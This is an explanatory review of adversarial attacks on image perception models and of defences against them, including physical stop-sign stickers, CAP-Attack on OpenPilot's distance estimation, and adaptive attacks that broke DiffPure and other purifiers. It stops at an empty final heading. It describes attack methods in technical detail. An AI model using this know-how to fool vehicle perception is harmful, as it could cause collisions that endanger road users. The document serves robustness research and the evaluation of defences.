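# Single-Stage and Multi-Layer Defences Against Adversarial Attacks on Perception Models

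## Attacks on perception models and the two ways of arranging a defence

A perception model is trained to turn sensor data into a description of the world. From one camera frame, it may produce a label ("stop sign"), a box around each pedestrian or a distance to the car ahead. Other models use sound or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Driver-assistance systems, robots and face-recognition gates act on these descriptions, so perception errors can affect what they do. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, traces how a misclassified object can lead to a bad plan and then a dangerous movement.

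An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would still read it correctly. Researchers showed in 2013 that image-recognising neural networks are easy to fool in this way, and have been proposing defences ever since. Some defences neutralise the change in one processing step. Others use several steps, so that one step can check, refuse or repair inputs that another let through.

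### How an attacker finds the change

A classifier that reads road signs might receive a picture of a stop sign measuring 128 by 128 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 49,152 values in total. It outputs a score for every kind of sign it covers. During training, a single number called the loss measures how wrong the scores are, and the gradient measures how the loss would change with a small shift in each of the model's internal weights. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient for the pixels instead. This shows, for each of the 49,152 values, whether brightening or darkening it would push the model away from "stop sign".

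Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the picture, y is its true label, J is the loss, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The method changes every pixel by the full budget at once, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as designed for speed rather than for the best result. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is slower and stronger. It takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping the total change to keep it within the budget.

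Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect of such faint changes to the way they add up. Suppose one unit in the network multiplies each of the 49,152 values by a weight of size 0.01, positive or negative, and sums the results. Raising each value by 8/255 where its weight is positive, and lowering it by the same amount where its weight is negative, shifts the sum by about 15. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts it by less than 0.1, because the changes mostly cancel out. A real network is more than one sum, but they argue that it behaves linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

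Attacks can greatly reduce accuracy on road signs. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025) trained a small network on 47 kinds of US sign that classified 84.93% of unattacked test pictures correctly. One fast-gradient step with a budget of 0.10 cut its accuracy to 17.26%, and ten PGD steps with the same budget cut it to 5.19%. Those budgets apply to rescaled pixel values, so they do not convert directly into brightness steps. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) tested German signs with a PGD budget of 0.03, which is closer to the usual 8/255, and the attack cut the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image network, by 47.38%.

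### From the image file to the street

These attacks all assume that the attacker can alter the image between the camera and the model, which someone standing at a junction cannot do. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2017) lists the problems with applying a full-image change to a real sign. The attacker cannot control the background, which differs from every viewpoint. A camera may not register a very faint change. Distance and angle change as the car approaches, and printers cannot reproduce some colours.

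Their method handles each obstacle within the search itself. A mask confines the change to part of the sign's surface. The search scores each candidate pattern by its average effect over many photographs of the sign, taken at different distances and angles and varied further by cropping and brightness changes. A penalty discourages patterns with colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To decide where to put the stickers, they first run the search over the whole sign, using a setting that favours altering few pixels, and look at where the changes concentrate.

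The resulting black and white stickers looked like street art. They made a classifier label a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. The team had trained the classifier themselves and had full access to it, and they cropped each picture around the sign by hand. With looser, partly random cropping, the rate fell to about 70%.

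An adversarial patch is a visible, local pattern, often printable, that makes a model err wherever it appears in view. The attacker can set the pixels inside the patch to any value but cannot change those outside it, so the limit is on area instead of brightness. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the same contrast in terms of norms, which measure the size of a change. A limit on the L∞ norm leads to small changes in many elements, while a limit on the L0 norm leads to changes in a few. Even a small patch can be effective. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that digitally placing a computed square at a random spot over 2.4% of each German road-sign picture reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer network)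 from 99.2% to 76.6%.

It is less clear whether printed attacks work on cars that people can buy. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that a published attack could succeed every time against certain functions of commercial systems, but that success rates overall were much lower than expected. One likely reason is that these systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so a brief misreading has no effect. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported strong results against commercial systems with patches that resemble advertising logos or graffiti. The threat to production cars seems real but uneven, and success rates against laboratory classifiers are a poor guide to it.

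### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's design and weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's outputs. A grey-box attacker is somewhere between the two, and might know the model's design but not its parameters. For defended systems, the useful grey-box case is an attacker who knows which defence is running but not the defence's parameters.

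A black-box attacker has no access to the model's gradient but can estimate it by sending the model slightly different inputs and observing how the scores change. NIST notes that recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build the attack on a substitute model and then use it on the real one. This method, called transfer, often works because different networks trained for the same task tend to make related mistakes.

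Attacks also differ in whether they take the defence into account. A static attack targets the undefended model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defence has been fully specified and exploits knowledge of it. Suppose engineers put a blur filter in front of the sign classifier. A static attacker computes a pattern for the bare classifier, but the filter smears it, so the defence looks excellent. An adaptive attacker includes the filter in the calculation and searches for a pattern that still works after blurring.

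Gradient-based attacks can still work when a defence is random or has no usable gradient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard methods. If a cleaning step has no usable gradient, the attacker runs it normally in the forward pass but computes the gradient as though the step left the image unchanged. If the defence acts at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

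A good score against static attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker, because it shows only that one particular search, tuned to a different target, failed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call resistance to such attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and they add the rule from cryptography that one should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence that fails against a static attack can be rejected, but one that survives still has to be tested against harder attacks designed to break it.

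Even tests that use adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested, are easy to get wrong. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which had already faced adaptive attacks from their own designers, and got around every one. Their attacks were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried. They concluded that nobody can automate the design of such attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly challenges that conclusion with a program that assembles an attack to suit each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks. However, it builds on techniques that people had worked out by hand.

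A white-box adaptive test is the reasonable default for a safety claim, even though few vandals hold the weights of a car's vision system. Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close approximation of the system. The mixed results on commercial cars suggest that this is harder than it sounds, at least for attacks that researchers built on other models. But every copy of a car model may run the same software, so one leak could expose them all. A black-box or static result is evidence about casual attackers only.

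### Detection, rejection and reconstruction

Three operations recur in defences that process the input.

- Detection decides whether an input has been attacked. Usually a detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold.
- Rejection refuses to give an output for an input judged suspicious. The rest of the system receives "no reading" in place of a label.
- Reconstruction, also called purification, replaces the input or part of it with a cleaned version before the perception model sees it.

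A single-stage defence acts in one functional step, in the model or just before it, and always passes a result on. A layered defence has two or more functional steps, at least one of which checks, rejects or repairs what another let through. These layers have nothing to do with the layers of a neural network: ResNet-50 has fifty network layers and, for this purpose, counts as one step. For a single camera frame the two designs look like this:

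- Single-stage: camera frame → reconstruction → perception model → "stop sign" → driving software.
- Layered: camera frame → detector. If the score is above the threshold: → rejection → "no reading" → fallback. If it is below: → reconstruction → perception model → "stop sign" → driving software.

Some defences are hard to classify as single-stage or multi-layer. A diffusion purifier, for example, uses an image-generating model to add noise to a frame and then remove noise over many iterations, which is intended to remove the attack as well. Although slow, it is a single-stage defence because it takes in one frame and outputs one frame, with no step in between that judges or rejects anything.

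Adversarial training also counts as single-stage, because the frame still goes straight into the model at run time. Engineers generate attacked inputs, label them correctly, and train the model on them. In an early trial on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on fast-gradient attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested with the same one-step attack they had trained on, a practice that Carlini and colleagues later warned is likely to overstate robustness. NIST nonetheless lists adversarial training among the few approaches that have held up, but notes that it requires more computation during training and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

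A detector on its own is the hardest defence to classify as single-stage or layered. Flagging an input as attacked gives no protection until something acts on the flag. If the system responds by withholding the label, the defence is layered, because detection and rejection are two functional steps. It cannot be single-stage, because it does not always pass a result on. When it withholds a label, something else has to take over, such as an earlier reading, another sensor or the driver.

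A single-stage defence is simple and fast, and gives an answer for every frame. In a multi-layer defence, a later step may catch what an earlier one missed, but this helps only to the extent that the steps do not all fail on the same input. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) observes that each defence tends to resist particular kinds of attack and that no single mechanism handles them all, which is a good reason to combine several. However, Tramèr and colleagues caution that an attacker often needs to defeat only one or two components of a complicated defence.

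### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the system handles correctly with the defence switched on. It shows how much the defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack. In the road-sign experiment by Saxena and colleagues, adding a masking defence to the normally trained ResNet-50 lowered clean accuracy from 99.2% to 96.1%.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still handles correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The strictest way to count gives credit for an image only if the model handles it correctly under every attack in the test. Without a defence, robust accuracy can fall to zero, as in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), where a normally trained classifier got 0 of 10,000 inputs right under 20-step PGD. For a defended model, the measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. A certified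 defence supports a lower bound, with a proof that, for given inputs, no attack within a stated budget can change the result.

The false alarm rate is the share of unattacked inputs that a detector flags as attacked. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also raises this rate, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a curve over all thresholds for any defence that rejects inputs. The rate also matters when comparing defences, because tests of layered defences commonly count rejecting an attacked frame as correct handling. Under that rule, a system that rejected every frame would have perfect robust accuracy, even though it would be useless on the road.

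Delay per frame is the time the defence adds between the camera and the label. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a picture every 33 milliseconds. The masking defence that Saxena and colleagues studied needs up to 666 runs of the classifier for one image. If each run takes one millisecond and they happen one after another, 666 runs take two thirds of a second, or about twenty frames.

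## One-step defences tested on a production driver-assistance model

OpenPilot is open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 250 supported car models and over 10,000 active users. OpenPilot's perception model, Supercombo, turns each camera frame into 6,472 numbers, including the positions of the lane lines and the distance to the car ahead. Makers such as Tesla keep their models closed, so OpenPilot gives outside researchers an unusual chance to attack and defend a network that drives real cars.

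In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six single-stage defences individually. For distance prediction, they ran Supercombo on recorded driving video from the public Comma2k19 dataset. For sign detection, they used YOLOv8, a popular object detector, to detect only stop signs in images from a public traffic-sign collection. No real or simulated car acted on the output, so the results measure errors on stored images rather than crashes.

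### The attacks

Chen and colleagues altered the images digitally, and on the video they altered only the region showing the car ahead. They used Gaussian noise, which adds random values, as a weak baseline. The gradient attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. They tried SimBA, which needs no gradient, on stop signs only. It changes the image slightly in one randomly chosen direction at a time and keeps the change if the model's score for the right answer falls. They also attacked stop signs with RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and the distance model with CAP-Attack, which Zhou and colleagues designed to attack adaptive cruise control.

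OpenPilot's camera runs at 20 frames a second, so CAP-Attack has 50 milliseconds per frame, too little time to compute a strong pattern from scratch. It therefore reuses the pattern from the previous frame, shifts and resizes it as the car ahead moves, and improves it a little. It alters only the pixels that most affect the predicted distance, and it penalises large changes to keep the pattern hard to see. In the main version, the attacker needs malware in the car that can rewrite camera frames before the model receives them.

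The time limit changes which attack is more dangerous. On stored video, Auto-PGD caused larger distance errors than CAP-Attack. In the driving simulator that Zhou and colleagues used, Auto-PGD had time for only five steps per frame and caused no hazard in 46.6% of runs, while CAP-Attack caused a collision in every run. Those runs had no emergency braking or driver intervention.

Chen and colleagues do not state a perturbation budget for any attack. Their results are therefore useful for comparing defences against the same attack, but of little use for judging which attack is more effective at the same budget.

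### Distance to the car ahead

For each frame, Chen and colleagues compared the distance predicted under attack with the model's prediction on the clean frame, and averaged the differences within each of four distance ranges. A positive average means that the model placed the car ahead farther away under attack than on the clean frame. Random noise caused an average error of at most 0.30 m in the undefended model. Auto-PGD caused an average error of 34.45 m when the car ahead was within 20 m, and between 8 and 9 m at longer ranges. The researchers suggest that nearby cars are easier to attack because they fill more of the picture.

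Overestimating the distance to the car ahead is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the model normally places a car at 15 m, an extra 34 m puts it at about 49 m, and cruise control may speed up or brake too late. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, errors above 10 m triggered sudden acceleration and then collisions. They also ran CAP-Attack on a real Lexus running OpenPilot as it approached a dummy car made of PVC pipe from 50 m away at 28 mph (45 km/h). The Lexus drove into the dummy under attack, whereas it had slowed down and followed it without the attack.

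An underestimate makes the car brake even though the gap is large enough. This is less likely to cause a frontal crash, but hard braking on a motorway endangers the traffic behind.

The table gives the average errors under Auto-PGD, in metres.

| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
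| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Randomisation | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
| Mixed adversarial training | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 |
| Diffusion restoration | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |

These are averages of signed errors, so large errors in opposite directions cancel out. The −0.20 m for randomisation could mean that nearly every prediction was right, or that half were about 10 m too long and half about 10 m too short. Chen and colleagues do not report the spread.

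**Median blurring and bit-depth reduction.** Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated odd pixels but preserves edges. Bit-depth reduction rounds colour values to fewer levels. With eight levels per colour instead of 256, for example, neighbouring levels are about 36 brightness steps apart, so rounding usually removes a change of 8 steps. Both filters helped beyond 40 m but did little at close range, where the danger is greatest. Against FGSM at 20 to 40 m, both increased the error, from 4.25 m to 6.19 m with blurring and to 6.04 m with rounding.

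At close range, median blurring removed 0.74 m of error under FGSM and 8.88 m under Auto-PGD. These results do not support the claim in the paper's discussion that blurring removed more than 10 m under these attacks.

Zhou and colleagues had already tested simple filters against CAP-Attack in the simulator, where the car acts on each prediction. They tried added noise, JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and median smoothing at several strengths. Some settings of JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction lowered the attack's success rate but also led to hazards when there was no attack. At every setting that was safe on clean frames, the attack succeeded every time. This is stronger evidence against the filters than the errors on stored video, although the two studies are not fully independent, since Xugui Zhou worked on both.

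**Randomisation** resizes and pads each frame by random amounts, or adds random noise, so that an attack pattern no longer lines up with the pixels the attacker computed it for. It cut the close-range error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 m to 5.04 m, but at 60 to 80 m it made the model underestimate the distance by about 21 m. A car 70 m away would then appear to be about 49 m away, which at 100 km/h shrinks the apparent gap from 2.5 seconds to 1.8.

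Chen and colleagues explain that a distant car covers few pixels, which random changes easily distort or erase. Their Gaussian-noise results suggest a more basic problem, which is that the defence itself causes almost all of the remaining error. Noise alone barely affected the undefended model, but with randomisation switched on, the errors across the four ranges were 4.51, −0.21, −11.44 and −24.18 m. The errors under Auto-PGD were close to these, and FGSM and CAP-Attack produced much the same pattern. The defence would therefore probably cause similar errors on an ordinary drive. A stop sign is still a stop sign after resizing, but a car's apparent size is a clue to its distance, so a defence developed for classifiers can make a distance-estimating model less accurate.

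**Adversarial training.** The standard formulation looks for model weights θ that minimise the loss L under the worst change δ within the budget ε:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum depends on the current weights, so the attack has to be recomputed as the model learns. Chen and colleagues give this formula but describe a simpler procedure. They generated 9,600 frames for each attack beforehand and retrained a separate copy of the model on each set. They retrained another copy on a mixture of 2,400 frames from each of the four attacks.

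The mixed model had the most even results. Under FGSM, Auto-PGD and CAP-Attack, its average error stayed below 6 m at every range and was never an underestimate. But under Gaussian noise, its average error at 60 to 80 m was −43.04 m, compared with an error of 0.14 m for the undefended model. With an error of that size, the model would estimate that a car 70 m away was only 27 m away, a distance covered in less than one second at 100 km/h.

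Chen and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which training for robustness improved the model at close range but harmed it further out. That explanation should apply to the other attacks too, yet at the same range the mixed model was off by only 0.16 m under FGSM, 1.47 m under Auto-PGD and 0.79 m under CAP-Attack. The three models that had each trained on just one of those attacks also handled distant noisy frames well, with errors between 0.05 m and −1.43 m. Because only one of the sixteen values is extreme, it is hard to tell whether it reflects a real weakness, a few disastrous frames or a mistake in the table. That value needs an explanation before anyone puts such a model in a car, because cameras produce mild noise at night or in rain.

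**Diffusion restoration.** DiffPIR purifies images with a pretrained diffusion model. After each denoising step, it pulls the result back towards the camera frame so that the restored image does not drift into an invented scene. It had the lowest close-range error under Auto-PGD, at 4.98 m, but its error under CAP-Attack was 8.42 m, compared with 4.73 m for randomisation and 4.89 m for mixed training. Beyond 40 m, it consistently made cars seem 2.65 to 5.27 m too close, even when the only disturbance was random noise.

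### Stop signs

The main score for the sign detector is mAP50, which the table gives in per cent. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The score combines precision, the share of reported stop signs that are real, with recall, the share of real stop signs that the detector reports.

| Defence | Gaussian noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
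|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.49 | 72.65 | 95.09 | 88.97 |
| Median blurring | 94.64 | 85.49 | 98.84 | 89.54 |
| Randomisation | 82.95 | 75.58 | 93.37 | 87.39 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 70.17 | 74.04 | 93.82 | 88.97 |
| Training on RP2 only | 55.13 | 40.78 | 88.13 | – |
| Mixed adversarial training | 90.57 | 88.63 | 87.90 | 81.95 |
| Diffusion restoration | 99.45 | 97.81 | 99.50 | 93.74 |

The undefended scores look wrong. Auto-PGD is a stronger search method than FGSM, yet it hardly harmed the detector, while random noise did the most damage. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists two similar patterns as signs that an attack is not working properly: one-step attacks beating iterative ones, and random sampling succeeding where gradient attacks fail. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result to the simplified, single-class task. Auto-PGD may also have been optimising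 the wrong objective. Its designers built it to cause misclassification, and Zhou and colleagues had to replace its objective before using it to attack distance predictions. The noise may also simply have been much stronger, but nobody can check this without the attack budgets. Under any of these explanations, a high score against Auto-PGD is weak evidence that a defence works.

Median blurring worked well against noise and FGSM, whose changes vary from pixel to pixel. It barely helped against RP2, whose sticker-like blocks are probably too large for a small median window to remove. Bit-depth reduction did not change precision, recall or mAP50 under RP2.

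The most damaging defence was adversarial training on a different attack from the one the detector then faced. A detector trained only on RP2 images scored 40.78% under FGSM, compared with 72.65% for the undefended detector. Its precision was 67.01% and its recall 60.40%. Training on FGSM or Auto-PGD images carried over better, and the FGSM-trained model reached 94.46% under noise. Under RP2, however, every retrained model found slightly more of the signs but scored below the undefended model's 88.97%, including the mixed model at 81.95%.

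Chen and colleagues tried contrastive learning on stop signs only, and it gave modest gains. This method trains the network to give similar internal descriptions to two altered versions of the same picture, and dissimilar ones to different pictures. It is meant to keep the description of an attacked sign close to that of its clean original. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed above 99%. Under FGSM, mAP50 rose by 3 to 7 points, depending on the training images, but recall fell from 61.04% to between 52.11% and 59.16%. Chen and colleagues call this performance strong and consistent, which is generous because the detector missed more stop signs than before.

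More recent tests with patches also found that adversarial training depends on a close match between training and attack. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo et al., 2026) counted an attack as successful if the detector missed, mislabelled or badly misplaced the object. Against RP2 patches on stop signs, JPEG compression lowered the success rate only from 70.1% to 68.2%. Adversarial training on patched stop signs lowered it to 15.3%, and worked about as well against two other kinds of stop-sign patch. When people wore rectangular patches, the same trained model barely reduced the success rate (67.6%, against 68.5% without a defence), and with square patches it did worse than no defence. Its mAP50 on ordinary images also fell, from 56.2% to 53.9%.

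Fooling the detector does not always make a car miss a stop. *Obfuscated Gradients* and similar work test a model alone, whereas *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested five stop-sign attacks on a whole driving system. The attacks fooled the detector about 45% of the time on average, but at common speeds none made the car run a stop sign, because the system was already tracking the sign before it needed to brake. A newer patch did cause missed stops in the simulator that Wu and colleagues used, most often at 40 km/h. The mAP50 scores can therefore rank defences for the detector, but they don't measure how often a car would miss a stop.

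### Time costs

The retrained models, adversarial and contrastive, add no processing time. The image filters took about 20 ms per frame on average, and DiffPIR took 1 to 2 seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 m every second, which gives these distances:

| Defence | Added time per frame | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, contrastive learning | none | 0 m |
| Image filters | about 20 ms | about 0.6 m |
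| DiffPIR | 1 to 2 s | 28 to 56 m |

A 20 ms delay takes up two fifths of the 50 ms between OpenPilot's camera frames, which may be tolerable if the rest of the software leaves room. DiffPIR is so slow that another 20 to 40 frames arrive before it finishes repairing the first. The old distance may still be roughly right if the car ahead is moving at the same speed, but if that car is stationary, the gap shrinks by 28 to 56 m during the delay. By comparison, the repair removed about 29 m of error under Auto-PGD. Chen and colleagues call the delay unacceptable and note that DiffPIR was not designed for real-time use.

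### Whether one defence is enough

Chen and colleagues conclude that no single defence can fully protect against all types of attack. They also call adversarial training straightforward and effective. The evidence that it is effective is weaker, because none of the attacks took the defence into account.

The paper describes no attack that included the filters in its calculation. The retrained models were tested on images from the same pool of ready-made attacked images as the training images, so the attack patterns had been computed for an earlier version of the network. Training on random noise alone cut the close-range error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 m to 7.43 m, compared with 16.83 m after training on FGSM. Because random noise teaches a model little about deliberate attacks, the improvement more likely came from retraining of almost any kind shifting the weights enough to spoil a pattern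 fitted to the old ones. If so, an attacker could simply compute a new pattern for the retrained model.

The negative conclusion holds despite this problem. Blurring and rounding left more than 25 m of close-range error under Auto-PGD, even though the attacker ignored them. The positive results are much less certain. *Obfuscated Gradients* re-tested the randomisation method that Chen and colleagues borrowed, using an attack that averaged over the random changes, and the method's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell to 0%. Adaptive re-tests have since lowered the scores of diffusion purifiers as well. Adversarial training has the best record of the three. In the *Obfuscated Gradients* re-tests, a version that recomputed its attacks during training kept 47% accuracy on small images, but that result may not hold for a model trained on a fixed set of attacked frames.

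Chen and colleagues suggest combining complementary filters or several models, but they did not test any combination. Their results show why running the defences one after another might not work: randomisation makes distant cars look much too close, and a later filter cannot restore the lost detail. It would make more sense to use randomisation only for nearby cars and diffusion only for attacked frames. However, the first requires knowing the car's distance, which is the value under attack, and the second requires a reliable attack detector.

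## Diffusion purification: removing the attack in one reconstruction step

DiffPIR, which took one to two seconds to restore each OpenPilot frame, belongs to a family of defences that began with DiffPure. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean attacked images and beat adversarial training in the paper's tests. Stronger attacks have since cut its measured robust accuracy by more than a third, and researchers still dispute how much of the remaining accuracy is real.

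### How DiffPure works

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to ordinary pictures and teaching a network to estimate that noise. Starting from pure noise, the trained network can produce an entirely new picture. DiffPure starts from a partly noised one instead:

1. It adds a set amount of random noise to the incoming image.
2. It runs the denoising model backwards from that noise level, in small steps, until no noise is left.
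3. It passes the result to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

The first step follows this formula:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · z

Here x_a is the attacked image, z is random noise drawn afresh each time, and t*, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise is added. As t* rises, α falls from 1 towards 0. Nie and colleagues mostly used t* = 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. With the standard noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a weight of 0.32. This noise typically shifts each colour value by about 40 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, five times the attacker's limit of 8. The model then denoises the image in 100 small steps to produce a clean-looking picture.

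The choice of t* involves a trade-off. Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as noise accumulates, so enough noise will drown out any attack. It will also drown out the object. Their second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + √(e^(2γ(t*)) − 1) · C₁ + γ(t*) · C₂

where a is the attacker's change, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with t*. With no noise, the last two terms vanish and the output is simply the attacked image. More noise loosens the limit. The limit is also never smaller than the attack itself, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, point out, so the theorem does not guarantee that purification removes anything.

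In the experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t* was 0.075 for attacks that make small changes to every pixel, 0.1 for attacks with a limit on their total (L2) size, and 0.15 for attacks that move pixels instead of recolouring them. A defender has to pick one value without knowing which attack will come. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) adds that using a single noise level for the whole image makes it hard to remove the attack and keep the content.

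### Why testing it is difficult

Static attacks fail against DiffPure. Perturbations computed for the CIFAR-10 classifier alone cut its accuracy to zero, but placing DiffPure in front of the classifier raised accuracy to 89.58%, about the same as on clean images. An adaptive attacker has to include the purifier in the calculation, which creates two problems.

The first is randomness. The purifier draws new noise on every run, so a gradient computed for one run may point the wrong way for the next. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker averages the gradient over k runs:

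gradient ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(g(f(x, zᵢ)), y)

Here f is the purifier, zᵢ is the noise in run i, g is the classifier, and L is its loss for the true label y. Nie and colleagues used 20 runs per attack step.

The other problem is memory, because software normally stores the intermediate results of every operation to compute a gradient, so 100 denoising steps need about 100 times the memory of one. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this by computing the gradient through a simpler substitute for the defence. The simplest substitute leaves the image unchanged, and a better one is a small network trained to imitate the defence.

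Whether an attack uses a stand-in for the defence can decide the result of a test. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) put a learned image-compression model in front of an ImageNet classifier, which then scored 78.73% on clean pictures. An attack with a budget of 4/255 that used the compression model's true gradients did no damage. Those gradients carried so little information that random numbers worked about as well. When the attack used gradients from an imitation network instead, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

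BPDA was a weaker test of DiffPure than the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the denoising one. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.40% under BPDA, and Nie and colleagues got a lower figure with the adjoint method. The adjoint method needs only a constant amount of memory, but its gradient is exact only if the solver's numerical error is small. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that gradients can vanish or explode over a long chain of denoising steps. It attributes the failure of earlier automated attacks on diffusion purifiers to this problem, along with memory use and randomness.

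### From 71% to 46%

DiffPure itself did not change between the following tests on CIFAR-10. All of them used a budget of 8/255.

In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported 71.29% robust accuracy for DiffPure on 512 randomly chosen test images, using AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. In 2023, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim re-tested it in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* and got 51.13%. They used PGD with EOT and replaced the adjoint method, which they found could overstate robustness. When the full gradient calculation did not fit in memory, they computed gradients through a surrogate purification process with fewer, longer steps.

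Li and colleagues then computed the full gradient with checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed. They ran 200 PGD steps with 20 noise draws each, three times, on 512 images. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.83%. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so the attack had probably reached the limit of this method. With 100 denoising steps per draw, each run required 400,000 denoising steps for one small image, not counting the backward passes.

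| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Source of the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, BPDA with EOT | stand-in | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with EOT | direct or surrogate | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, PGD with EOT | full, with checkpointing | 45.83% |

The last drop may be smaller than it looks. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) lists two PGD results for DiffPure from the earlier literature, 51.13% with a large classifier and 46.84% with a smaller one, and the difference is nearly as large as that between the two re-tests. The safest reading is that DiffPure gets roughly half of these images wrong under a careful attack, and that the original test missed about half of the successful attacks.

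The re-tests also reversed the comparison with adversarial training. Li and colleagues compared DiffPure, in a faster five-step version, with several adversarially trained classifiers. The best of these kept 70.72% accuracy under the kind of attack it had trained on, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. DiffPure did much better under attacks the classifier had not trained on. It kept 60.8% under an attack with an L2 limit, compared with 28.98% for the classifier, and 44.3% compared with 8.48% under an L1 limit, which caps the sum of all the changes.

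Even with exact gradients, an attack that stops too early can make a purifier look more robust than it is. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on web-shop pages read by AI agents, using gradients through every denoising step. Continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. This check used only 20 pages, so the second figure could plausibly be between 2.5 and 30 points. At a budget of 128/255, which is enough to turn any page plain grey, the two purifiers still scored 30% and 35% on ten pages. Some of that accuracy may come from lucky guesses by the agent, but it is also what one would expect if the attack was still missing perturbations that work.

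### Compression, randomness and geometry

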